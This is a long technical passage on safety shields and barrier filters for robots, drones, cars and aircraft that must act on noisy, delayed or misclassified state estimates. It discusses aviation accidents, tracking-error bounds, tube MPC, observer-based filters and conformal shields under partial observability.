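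Bolla then added a random horizontal error, at each decision, to the position the filter received for every object the robot wasn't touching. With a median error of 3.18 millimetres, the filter lost 70% of its safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of tasks with varying object layouts. It lost 34% on LIBERO-10, but that estimate is uncertain enough that the true loss could be small.

Part of the loss occurred because the filter reacts only to new violations. If the position error makes an object seem to have already moved more than 5 millimetres, the filter treats the rule as broken and ignores further pushes, which led to missed overrides. When Bolla removed this effect, so that the errors affected the filter only through the predicted motion, the losses fell to 39% and 21%.

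Choosing a safe replacement required a more accurate state estimate than recognizing danger did. In a test on saved decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, where the estimate had a median error of 2.35 millimetres, the filter scored 0.95 at recognizing dangerous proposals (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But when safe alternatives existed, it picked one only 61% of the time, compared with 100% using the exact state and 28% choosing at random. This is a problem for any shield that has to choose between several replacements. A shield with a fixed backup, such as braking, doesn't have to choose, but it works only where that backup is safe.

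Real estimators did worse than their typical error suggested. One network that estimated positions from images had a median error of 0.56 millimetres for bystander objects, but one reading in ten was off by more than 3.4 millimetres. The median doesn't capture these rare large errors, which cause missed overrides. The filter kept 6.5 points less of its safety gain with this network than with random errors of a similar median. The network was also less accurate for the objects the robot was handling, and at a quarter of decisions its errors made a rule look already broken, which kept the filter from intervening.

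An error in the model could reduce correct choices more than an error in the state. On LIBERO-10, a friction value that was 10% too low reduced correct choices to 69%, and one that was 10% too high reduced them to 64%. A median position error of more than 9 millimetres reduced them only to 82%.

These exact thresholds apply to small simulated objects and rules measured in millimetres, and some are based on fewer than 20 decisions. On the hardware tested, the filter is also too slow for a real robot. It took 5 to 8 seconds on average when the first proposal was unsafe, while the robot executes each decision in a quarter of a second.

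### When the planner and the shield share an error

In the tests with random errors, only the filter received wrong positions, and the policy still received correct images. If a planner and its shield instead use the same estimate, a single fault can cause errors in both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Suppose a planner proposes something dangerous in 1% of situations and the shield gives the wrong verdict in 0.1%. If the two errors are independent, they coincide in one situation out of 100,000. But if the shield's errors all come from bad distance readings that also cause the planner to propose something dangerous, they coincide in one out of 1,000. Dangerous actions then get past the shield a hundred times as often as they would if the errors were independent.

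For the car, a camera that overestimates the gap by 3 metres could make a careful planner brake too late. The planner brakes at an estimated 40 metres, the shield accepts that distance based on the same estimate, and the car hits the obstacle without any override. In such cases, which Or calls silent failures, the system keeps running normally while acting on wrong information about the world. A low override count can therefore mean either that the planner is safe or that the shield relies on the same wrong estimate.

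When a single network both proposes and evaluates actions, the two functions are even less independent than two programs that share a camera. *Towards Safe World Models* lists shared representations and shared training data as sources of common-mode failure in such systems. The shield needs at least one relevant measurement that the planner's error cannot affect, such as a radar distance to compare with the camera's estimate.

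### Qantas Flight 72

Two aviation cases show what can happen when automatic protection acts on a false estimate of the aircraft's state. In both, the protection overrode human pilots rather than a software planner, and the pilots had better information than the computers.

The false data concerned the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Lowering the nose reduces the angle, so automatic protection pushes the nose down when the measured angle is high.

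On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three units for measuring air data and motion began sending brief false values marked as valid. Within two seconds, the autopilot disconnected. The ATSB attributes this to a disagreement between the autopilot's two channels, one of which used the middle value of the three units while the other used only the faulty unit. The captain took over and flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments because his own readings were fluctuating.

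The flight control computers could still override him. For most quantities, they used the middle value of the three units, but the angle-of-attack sensors were a special case. One was on the left of the fuselage and two were close together on the right, so sideways airflow could shift both right-hand readings and outvote a more accurate left-hand one. The computers therefore averaged the left sensor and one of the right sensors, with the following protection against faults:

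- If either value strayed too far from the middle value of all three, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- If the deviation lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
- After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average without the usual limit on sudden changes.

This worked for a single spike and for a permanent fault, but failed when one spike ended within a second and another was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began. The faulty unit then reported 50.6 degrees while the other reported 2.3, and the computers accepted an average of about 26.

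Two protective functions responded by moving the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, a total of 10 degrees. The nose dropped, and the captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but his input had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and this time the pilots' inputs had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

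The limits on the protection probably prevented a worse outcome. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if a high reading lasted at least two seconds. The computers would have rejected a faulty unit after one second, so these spikes could not have triggered a dive at that height. The other function worked only at high speed. In simulations of a false dive just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude even if the pilots did nothing.

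The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this design flaw had changed an aircraft's path. Peer reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment had missed the flaw. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm to remove it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to improve the 737 MAX's handling at high angles of attack. It wasn't intended as a general safety shield, but like one, it could act against the pilots' commands. When it detected a high angle of attack during manual flight with the flaps up, it turned the horizontal stabilizer, the large movable surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

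MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, it used the sensor with the 21-degree error. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots pulled back on the control column and used electric switches to turn the stabilizer back. Each use of the switches reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later if the false high reading persisted.

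Pulling the column back normally stops the stabilizer from pushing the nose down, but the designers had designed this cutout not to work while MCAS was active. The pilots' corrections became too small to undo the repeated commands, and the force needed on the column rose above 100 pounds, exceeding the regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the evening before. After more than three minutes, they recognized the unwanted movement and cut power to the stabilizer motor. They then adjusted the stabilizer by hand and landed in Jakarta.

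Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds, but its manuals and training didn't mention MCAS. Its simulator tests didn't cover repeated activation, and they covered an unwanted stabilizer movement of only 0.6 degrees, while the final design allowed 2.5 degrees at low speed. On the A330, the false command ended after about two seconds. The 737's stabilizer stayed where MCAS had left it until something moved it back, so a limit on each activation did not limit the total effect.

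On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed about six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa (US Federal Aviation Administration [FAA], *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). It too had received false angle-of-attack data. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and MCAS's authority over the stabilizer as separate safety issues.

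The redesign addressed all three. Aviation Today (2020) reports that the new software compares both sensors and switches off MCAS for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by at least 5.5 degrees for a set time. The Lion Air readings differed by almost four times that much. MCAS can now act only once for each high-angle event, and pilots must always be able to control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone.

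### Independent sensors and limits on authority

The accidents support two design rules, though both have drawbacks. A shield should not rely on a single measurement, and a false override should not be able to overpower every correction.

When two sensors disagree, the software can't tell from their readings alone which one is wrong. The revised 737 software turns MCAS off in this case, so the pilots lose its help even if they need it later. Using two equally reliable sensors instead of one also roughly doubles the chance of a sensor fault. The braking car's shield could instead use the shorter of two distance readings, which would prevent some missed overrides but cause more unnecessary ones.

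A third sensor allows a majority vote, which is safe only if two sensors don't fail in the same way. If two of the A330's units had been wrong by a similar amount at the same time, the computers would have rejected the correct one. Airbus had judged this extremely improbable. On Flight 72, two units worked correctly throughout, but the software still accepted bad data from the third.

Limiting a shield's authority makes false overrides less harmful but real rescues harder. If the car's shield can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared, a false alarm causes gentler braking, but the shield must start braking 66.7 metres from a real obstacle instead of 40. The unconscious F-16 pilot described earlier survived because the collision-avoidance system could take over completely.

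Letting the planner cancel an override is useful only if the planner has better information than the shield. The Qantas captain could tell that his own displays were unreliable, and he had other displays that worked. A software planner that reads the same false estimate as the shield has no such advantage, and if it could cancel overrides, it could cancel correct ones.

A designer can also make a shield wait for a dangerous reading to persist, as the A330's stall protection did near the ground. This filters out brief spikes but delays the shield's response to every real danger. At 20 metres per second, the car would travel 40 metres during a two-second wait, which is its entire stopping distance.

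## How much margin do bounded tracking and estimation errors require?

The missed overrides in the last section happened because the shield treated its estimate as exact. If engineers can bound the error, the shield can allow for it. Suppose the difference between the actual state $s$ and the estimated state $\hat s$ always lies in a known set $E$. The shield then passes a command $a$ only if it is safe from every state that fits the estimate:

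$$R(a,s) \subseteq C \quad \text{for every } s \text{ with } s-\hat s \in E.$$

The shield can require a command to be safe from every state that fits the estimate. The actual state is one of these, so it stays in the recoverable set $C$ as long as the shield always finds such a command. This requirement causes more needless overrides, since a command that is safe from the actual state may be unsafe from another state that fits the estimate.

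The same idea works for a vehicle that can't follow its plan exactly. The known set then surrounds the planned state, and the planner has to choose a path along which every state in the set is safe.

### FaSTrack: a bound on straying from the plan

Planners often use a simplified model because a detailed one takes too long to search. A planner may treat a drone as a point that can change direction instantly, for example. The real drone has to tilt first, so it swings wide at corners, and the wind pushes it further off the path. Engineers commonly enlarge the obstacles by a rule-of-thumb margin, but Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021), in *FaSTrack*, point out that this guarantees nothing. The method, which Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FaSTrack*, first published, calculates the margin instead:

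1. The engineer writes down two models. The planning model, with state $p$, is simple enough to search quickly. The tracking model, with state $s$, describes the real vehicle in detail, including its command limits and the strongest wind.
2. Subtracting one from the other gives the relative state $r = s - Qp$, where the matrix $Q$ matches up the variables that the two models share. For the drone, $r$ contains its position relative to the planned point and its own speed and tilt.
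3. A computer solves a pursuit game by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The vehicle chases the planned point, which always makes the worst possible move, while the wind blows in the worst possible direction. The value $V(r)$ is the largest distance that will ever open up between them if the vehicle responds perfectly from $r$ onwards.
4. The smallest value of $V$ is the tracking error bound. A vehicle that starts in a relative state with this value can stay within the bound forever.
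5. During operation, the software enlarges every detected obstacle by the bound, and the planner finds a path for the point around the enlarged obstacles.
6. Any controller may steer while the vehicle is well inside the bound. At the edge, a safety controller takes over and sends

$$u_s^* = \arg\min_{u_s} \max_{u_p,\,d} \nabla V(r)\cdot g(r,u_s,u_p,d),$$

where $g$ is the rate of change of $r$, $u_s$ the vehicle's command, $u_p$ the planned point's move and $d$ the wind.

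Step 6 is itself a shield, with the tracking controller as its planner. Steps 1 to 4 run in advance and need no map, because they involve only relative states. They also work with any planner that respects the planning model's limits.

The tracking error bound depends on the planned speed and the vehicle's acceleration limit, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the planned point moves along a line at up to 1 metre per second and can reverse instantly, while the vehicle can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. If both are moving forward at 1 metre per second and the point reverses, the vehicle needs one second to match its velocity, and their relative position changes by 1 metre in that time. A vehicle that was trailing by 50 centimetres ends up trailing by 50 centimetres in the new direction. The bound is therefore 50 centimetres, or $w^2/a$ for a planned speed $w$ and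 an acceleration limit $a$, so doubling the planned speed quadruples the required margin.

Herbert and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, which were position and velocity along three axes and tilt and tilt rate about two axes. They solved the game separately for each axis to keep the grids small. The planned point could move at up to 0.5 metres per second along each axis, and wind could add up to 0.1 metres per second. The resulting bound on tracking error was 0.81 metres along each axis.

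The drone then crossed a 24-metre space with obstacles it could detect only within 2 metres, replanning whenever it detected a new part of an obstacle. It stayed within the bound throughout the flight, and the box around the planned point never touched an obstacle. Each cycle took about 25 milliseconds, well within the 100 available. The simulated drone obeyed the same equations as the tracking model, so the test confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the model describes a real drone accurately.

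The margin is large for such a slow flight. It rules out flying through any gap narrower than 1.62 metres, even before counting the drone's width. The sensor's range must also be at least twice the bound plus the length of one planning step, or 1.67 metres here.

If the vehicle can't keep up with the planned point, the game has no finite bound. For this case, Chen and colleagues compute a bound that grows with time, so the planner leaves more room around the later parts of a path. They also shrink the goal region by the bound, so the real vehicle is inside the original goal when the planned point reaches the smaller one.

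### Tubes, and where the next plan starts

Tube-based predictive control also surrounds the plan with a set that contains the actual state. *Model predictive control for linear uncertain systems using integral quadratic constraints* (2021) describes the tube as a set around a nominal trajectory, the path that the plant would follow without disturbances. As in *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019), the plant receives the command

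$$u = \bar u + K(x - \bar x),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar u$ are the planned state and command. The feedback gain $K$ pushes the plant back towards the plan.

This feedback keeps the tube narrow. Suppose that in each cycle, the feedback halves any existing deviation and disturbances push the robot sideways by up to 10 centimetres. The deviation then never exceeds 20 centimetres, because halving 20 and adding 10 gives 20. The planner therefore only has to keep the planned position at least 20 centimetres from the walls. Without feedback, the deviation could reach 2 metres after 20 cycles.

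Predictive controllers replan in every cycle, and ordinary ones start each new plan from the measured state. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) proves that a solution always exists in the next cycle, provided that the plant arrives exactly where the plan predicted. If a robot's plans must stay at least 20 centimetres from a wall and a disturbance pushes the robot to within 5 centimetres, a new plan from the measured position breaks this rule at its first step, so the planner finds no solution.

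Starting from the planned state avoids this, because the rest of the old plan still keeps the required margin from the wall. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) starts from the planned state but also uses the measured state in the optimisation. *Combined Robust and Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Models of Different Granularity* (2020) describes a compromise from earlier work, in which the optimiser may choose any starting point whose tube contains the actual state. The old planned state is always an option, so a solution still exists, and the plant reaches its target faster.

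FaSTrack can also replan from either the actual or the planned state. The 2017 algorithm moves the planned point to the drone's position after every step and sets the relative state to zero. But on a real drone, this resets only the relative position. The drone's speed and tilt don't change, and at the wrong speed it may already be outside the set of states for which the bound holds. It may also be inside an enlarged obstacle, where a new path can't start. The 2021 version requires only that the vehicle start within the bound around the planned point, so the planner can continue from the planned state.

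If the controller has only an estimate of the state, the feedback responds to estimation error as well as to real deviations, so the game or tube calculation must include that error as another disturbance. *Adaptive Output Feedback MPC with Guaranteed Stability and Robustness* (2025), for example, plans one tube for the estimated state and another for the commands. It proves that if a solution exists in one cycle, shifting both tubes forward by one step gives a solution for the next.

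### Barrier conditions with an error bound

A barrier filter limits how fast the safety margin $h$ may fall. For a plant whose commands enter the equations linearly, $\dot h = L_fh(x) + L_gh(x)\,u$. The first term is the change in $h$ without any command, and $L_gh$ is the effect of the command. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, evaluate everything at the estimated state and subtract an allowance for its error:

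$$L_fh(\hat x) + L_gh(\hat x)\,u - \varepsilon\,(A + B\|u\|) \geq -\gamma h(\hat x).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible error of the estimate. $A$ is the most that $L_fh$ and $\gamma h$ can change per unit of error, and $B$ is the same for $L_gh$. The allowance grows with the size of the command because a larger command does more harm if its effect differs from the filter's prediction. If the condition holds at the estimated state, the ordinary barrier condition holds at the actual state.

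For the braking car with gain 1, a gap error of up to 3 metres adds exactly 3 metres to the required margin. If the planner holds speed, the filter first restrains it at an estimated gap of 63 metres instead of 60.

The filter's condition requires more margin for speed error than full braking needs. Suppose the gap is known exactly, the measured speed is 20 metres per second, and the true speed may be up to 21. Full braking is safe if the estimated leftover distance $h$ is at least 4.1 metres, because stopping from 21 metres per second takes 44.1 metres rather than 40. The condition requires 6.2 metres, of which 4.2 cover the longer braking distance. The other 2 arise because the formula counts the car's faster approach and the changed effect of its brakes as two separate dangers, although they cancel under full braking. When $h$ is between 4.1 and 6.2 metres, the filter therefore finds no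 permissible command, even though full braking would be safe.

Dean and colleagues also ask how large an error a given barrier can tolerate. The condition has a solution if the command's effect on $h$ is larger than the uncertainty about that effect, or if the plant would stay safe without any command. The first case assumes that commands can be arbitrarily strong, so a real machine may tolerate less error.

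Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) were the first to test such a filter on hardware, in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They drove a Segway at 1 metre per second towards a line 2 metres from its starting point. The Segway estimated its position with an onboard camera, and they set $\varepsilon$ to 0.4 metres after comparing the camera's estimates with motion-capture measurements. With an ordinary barrier filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the actual position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the error allowance, both stayed behind the line. The experiment used one simple manoeuvre with errors in one variable.

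### Two designs that use an observer

The condition above assumes that a single reading is enough to estimate the whole state. Many sensors don't provide enough information for this. A single position reading, for example, contains no information about speed. An observer estimates the state by combining successive readings with a model of the plant and the commands sent to it. In *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, Agrawal and Panagou (2022) developed two filters for use with observers.

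The first needs an input-to-state stable observer. Its error starts below a known limit and stays below a curve $M(t)$, which falls towards a floor set by the disturbances and sensor noise. If $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of state error, the actual state is safe whenever

$$h(\hat x) - L\,M(t) \geq 0.$$

The filter applies a barrier condition to this reduced margin, using the observer's equations to predict how the estimate will change. As the estimate improves, the filter restricts the planner less. If the error shrinks faster than the plant can approach the boundary, the filter may not need $M(t)$.

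The second design accepts any bounded-error observer, meaning one that supplies a set containing the actual state. The set can have any shape and can grow, for instance while a drone has no position signal. The filter looks for a command that satisfies the barrier condition at every state in the set. To keep this calculation fast, Agrawal and Panagou assume that the sign of each command's effect is the same throughout the set. For a car, if steering left helps at one state in the set, it must help at all of them, though the amount can vary.

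They found no general rule for which design is less cautious. In simulation, a quadrotor using the second design flew around a round obstacle even though its position readings were off by up to 5 centimetres and its tilt readings by up to 5 degrees. It hit the same obstacle when it used an ordinary barrier filter. They also gave a small real drone a figure-of-eight path that crossed a physical barrier. The drone stayed clear of the barrier with the second design, but with the ordinary filter it slowed down and still crashed.

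An observer can also track other road users. Quan, Zhou and colleagues simulated two cars changing lanes towards each other in *Observer-Based Environment Robust Control Barrier Functions for Safety-critical Control with Dynamic Obstacles* (2024). Their filter leaves a margin for the observer's error about the other car rather than for the worst possible error of a single reading, which reduces needless caution.

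### A learned margin

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, August 2026) compared existing filters as the estimation error grew. Filters that add a margin at the estimated state tended to allow collisions, because their margins didn't grow enough with the error. Filters that require one command to be safe for the whole error set tended to be too conservative. If a robot heads straight for a pillar and may be slightly left or right of the pillar's centre, no single steering command is right for both cases, so the robot dithers in front of it.

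Rober and colleagues evaluate the command's effect at the estimated state and take the worst case over the error set only for the terms that don't involve the command. This lets the robot commit to one side. The filter can then check whether the chosen command leaves enough slack to cover the uncertainty about its effect. If it does, the command provably satisfies the barrier condition at the actual state.

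They then trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation. The network receives the estimated state and the error bound and outputs a margin. It first learned to imitate the calculated margin, then practised in simulated runs that penalized violations, large corrections and unnecessary margin. These are the results for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, at the larger of two reported error levels, over 1,000 runs per filter:

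| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs out of time | Mean time to goal | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed small margin | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed large margin | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Adaptive margin | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| One command for the whole error set | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case without the command's effect | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
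| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The filter that covers the whole error set was just as safe here and took only slightly longer to reach the goal. The learned filter's main advantage on the quadrotor is that it computes about 80 times faster.

Rober and colleagues also tested the learned filter on a four-legged robot that estimated its position from its own movements. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a 15-centimetre sideways error. The robot hit an obstacle in three of ten runs with an ordinary barrier filter and in none of ten with the learned one. Ten safe runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. The 1,000 simulated runs are stronger evidence, but the errors in them were constant offsets within the stated bound, much like those in training. The learned margin has no formal guarantee, because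 the network may output too small a margin in unfamiliar states.

### Delay

A delayed reading shows where the plant was, so a shield can treat the delay as uncertainty about how far the plant has moved since. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) builds this uncertainty into the game for discrete shields. If readings are up to $\delta$ steps old, the shield has an earlier state and the $\delta$ commands that followed it, from which it can compute every state the plant could be in now. It permits a command only if the system can still win the game from all of those states while readings remain late.

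Knowing the recent commands can remove much of the uncertainty. Suppose the water-tank reading is one second old and the valve has been closed since it was taken. The level can only have stayed the same or fallen by up to 1 litre, so a reading of 93 litres still permits opening the valve. A shield that ignored the valve's position would have to allow for up to 2 litres of inflow, and could permit opening the valve only at readings up to 91 litres.

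The pending commands make the game much larger, and in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the delay. To limit this growth, the algorithm solves the game for a delay of one step and discards every state from which the system can't win before moving on to two steps. It can discard these states because the system can't win from them under a longer delay either. For a shield that protects pedestrians at a crossing, the computation took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps.

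In a driving simulator, Cano Córdoba and colleagues used these shields on a deliberately reckless driving program. With longer delays, the shield braked earlier and for longer, often for dangers that never arose. It prevented all collisions in the tested scenarios. In the pedestrian tests, rounding errors in the grid occasionally led to stuck states, but no violation followed.

Delay reduced the number of treasures a shielded robot collected in a grid world where a child chased it. Without delay, the robot collected 42.5 treasures on average and the shield intervened 91 times in 2,000 steps. With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 26.8 and the shield intervened 122 times. These shields replaced an unsafe action with the one that kept the robot as many steps as possible from any unsafe state. An alternative rule favours states with high controllability, which *Towards Responsible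 AI* (2025) defines as the largest delay under which a state is still safe. This rule gave similar results but takes more computation.

### The tank and the car

For the water tank with exact readings, the shield permits opening the valve up to 93 litres and closing it from 4 litres. If a reading may be wrong by $e$ litres in either direction, a reading of $\ell$ means that the tank holds between $\ell - e$ and $\ell + e$. Opening is safe if even the highest of these levels is at most 93, and closing is safe if even the lowest is at least 4. The limits therefore become

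$$\text{open up to } 93 - e, \qquad \text{close from } 4 + e.$$

With an error of 2 litres, the shield permits opening up to a reading of 91 and closing from a reading of 6.

The braking car has three errors at once. Its gap reading may be 3 metres too long, its speed reading 1 metre per second too low, and its brakes may respond 0.2 seconds late. If the speed reads 20 metres per second, the car may be travelling at 21, so the estimated gap must be at least

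$$3 + \frac{21^2}{2 \times 5} + 0.2 \times 21 = 3 + 44.1 + 4.2 = 51.3 \text{ metres.}$$

This is 11.3 metres more than with exact readings and instant brakes.

When all the errors are zero, the car stops 11.3 metres short of the obstacle. The shield now always overrides a planner that would have braked safely at 45 metres. Even a car whose speed reads zero needs an estimated gap of $3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 3.3$ metres, because it may still be rolling at 1 metre per second.

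### Where the bounds come from

Some bounds follow from a proof about the estimator, and *Observer-based Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Systems* (Wang and Xu, 2021) gives three examples. An interval observer calculates an upper and a lower limit for the state, so the midpoint is wrong by at most half the distance between them. An exponentially stable observer has an error that shrinks at a known rate from its initial size. For certain neural networks, a bound follows from the error on the training examples and how densely those examples cover the possible inputs. All three bounds rest on further assumptions, such as a limit on the initial error. Dean and colleagues use the link between training data and the error bound to choose where to collect more data, which is wherever the barrier tolerates only small errors.

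Other bounds come from measurements, which cover only the conditions in which engineers took them. Cosner and colleagues obtained their 0.4-metre bound this way. Agrawal and Panagou estimated the disturbances on their real drone while it hovered, although fast flight can produce stronger aerodynamic forces. For the drone's position, they used a Kalman filter, a standard observer for noisy readings, to compute a region that should contain the actual state with 99.8% probability. Even if that figure is right, the drone is outside the region for about seven seconds per hour. An error that exceeds its limit at a known rate is not strictly bounded, so it calls for a different kind of guarantee.

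### When an error exceeds its bound

The proof no longer applies once an error exceeds its bound, but an accident may not follow. In one simulation by Dean and colleagues, the estimation error reached 0.201 when the filter allowed for 0.2, and the machine stayed safe. Some of the margin is usually unused because the other errors are rarely all at their worst at the same moment. But if the car's gap reading is 4 metres too long instead of 3 and its other errors are at their limits, the car is one metre short of the distance it needs to stop and hits the obstacle at about 3.2 metres per second.

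Another advantage of FaSTrack is that its value function also covers states outside the bound. If an unusually strong gust pushes the drone into a relative state with a value of 1.2 metres, the drone can still stay within 1.2 metres of the planned point once the wind returns to its assumed limits. The planner could enlarge the obstacles to match until the drone has caught up.

### When the margin leaves no command

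A larger margin protects against larger errors, but if it is too large, no command can satisfy it. For the water tank, this happens when the reading can be off by 47 litres. Suppose the valve is closed and the reading is 47. The tank may hold 94 litres, so opening the valve could make it overflow, or it may hold only 1 litre, so leaving the valve closed for another second could empty it. If the error is at most 46 litres, at least one action is allowed at every reading.

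Other systems are left with no allowed path or control input much sooner. A drone with FaSTrack's 0.81-metre bound can't plan a path through an ordinary doorway. The car's measurement-robust filter has no solution in some states where full braking would still keep the car safe, so, like the other barrier filters, it needs full braking as a fallback.

Engineers can also reduce the margin by planning at a lower speed. Halving the speed cuts the tracking bound to a quarter in the one-dimensional example. At 10 metres per second, the car with its three errors needs 17.3 metres instead of 51.3. But 3.3 metres of that margin doesn't depend on speed, so a car that has to park closer than that to a wall needs a more accurate sensor at short range.

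## What can a shield guarantee when learned perception sometimes names the wrong state?

The margins in the last section work for errors with a known size limit. A network that sorts camera images into categories is usually right, but a wrong label can be far from the truth. If the network occasionally mistakes the left edge of a taxiway for the right edge, the only error bound that always holds is the full width of the taxiway, and a shield with that margin would permit almost nothing. A shield can instead account for how often the network makes each mistake, but its guarantee then holds only with some probability.

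### Beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent can't see. After each step, the agent receives an observation $o$, which has probability $Z(o \mid s)$ in state $s$. With learned perception, the observation is the network's label, and $Z$ lists how often the network gives each label in each true state.

From its past actions and observations, the agent can compute a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

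$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s')\,\sum_{s} \mathcal{P}(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'')\,\sum_{s} \mathcal{P}(s,a,s'')\,b(s)}.$$

The inner sum predicts where the action leads, $Z$ gives more weight to states that tend to produce the observed label, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an aircraft is taxiing either left or right of the centre line, with probability 0.5 each, and stays on the same side between images. The network outputs "left" for 80% of images taken on the left and 30% of those taken on the right. After one "left" label, the probability that the aircraft is on the left is $0.5 \times 0.8 / (0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3) = 8/11$, or 73%. The planner then proposes "steer right", which is safe only if the aircraft is on the left.

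### Counting every possible state

The support shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* tracks the belief's support, which is the set of states with a probability above zero, and ignores how probable each state is. A support is winning if some strategy is sure to avoid violations from every state in it. The shield permits an action only if every support that could result is winning. In the taxiing example, the aircraft could still be on the right after a "left" label, so the shield blocks "steer right".

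A support can be losing even if each of its states is winning, because there may be no single action that is safe in all of them, as with the robot heading for the pillar. Gathering information can help. In one test by Carr and colleagues, the agent had to evade a faster robot and could scan the whole grid instead of moving. When the shield blocked moves in two directions, the agent scanned, which made the support smaller.

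Like the water-tank shield, the support shield requires information only about what is possible, not how likely it is. In six small tasks, unshielded agents broke a safety rule in an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 training episodes, and shielded agents never did. A shield with only avoidance rules can end up blocking every action. Carr and colleagues prevent this by also requiring that the goal stay reachable.

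A plant with 50 states has up to about $10^{15}$ supports. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) avoids listing them all by using a logic solver to search backwards from the goal. The method works on models with billions of supports. It may miss some winning supports, which makes the shield stricter but not unsafe. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller sub-shields that cap the size of the support.

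Learned perception causes a more basic problem, because a network may occasionally confuse almost any two states. The support, which is the set of states with nonzero probability, then stays large. A state with a probability of one in ten thousand restricts the shield as much as one with a probability of one half.

### Sets that usually contain the true state

The conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues ignores the least likely states. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a network's single answer into a set of answers. For 95% coverage, a typical version works like this:

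1. Engineers collect, say, 99 images with known true states that the network hasn't seen in training.
2. They score each image by how little probability the network gave to the true state, for example 0.2 if it gave 80%.
3. They sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the set contains the true state with at least 95% probability.

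The shield permits an action only if it is allowed in every state in the set. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, so the set contains every state to which the network assigns a probability of at least 10%. If the network rates an image 95% "left" and 5% "right", the set is {left} and the shield permits "steer right". If it rates an image 70% "left" and 30% "right", the set is {left, right} and the shield blocks "steer right".

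Scarbro and colleagues analysed a simulated taxiing task with runs of up to 30 steps. Raising the coverage above 95% reduced failures but produced larger sets of possible states, so the aircraft more often got stuck with no action that was safe for every state in the set. At 95%, it rarely got stuck and completed more runs than an aircraft whose shield relied on the network's single label.

The shield is meant to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that each permitted action has a risk within the limit, assuming perfect perception and the safest possible actions from then on. Scarbro and colleagues leave the proof of this to future work, along with any guarantee for a whole run. Their bound on total risk applies only when perception is perfect.

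### A shield changes which images the network sees

The local guarantee is hard to prove because coverage is an average over the calibration images. Say the network's sets contain the true state in 99% of images near the centre line but only 75% near the edge. If one calibration image in six was taken near the edge, the average is 95%. If the shield's overrides then cause the aircraft to spend half its time near the edge, coverage drops to 87%, even though the network hasn't changed.

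Scarbro and colleagues took their images from random positions on the taxiway. They suggest collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating, and repeating. But each recalibration changes the shield, which again changes where the aircraft goes.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) solves a similar problem for a car and a pedestrian who reacts to it. After each round, the method recalibrates the safety distance and adds the most that the next change of plan could shift the pedestrian's path. If the data support a distance of 1.2 metres and the new plan could shift the pedestrian by 0.3 metres, the car keeps 1.5 metres away. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies a similar correction to controllers based on barrier functions. The pedestrian method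 assumes that small changes of plan have limited effects, which may not hold for learned perception because a small camera movement can flip an image label.

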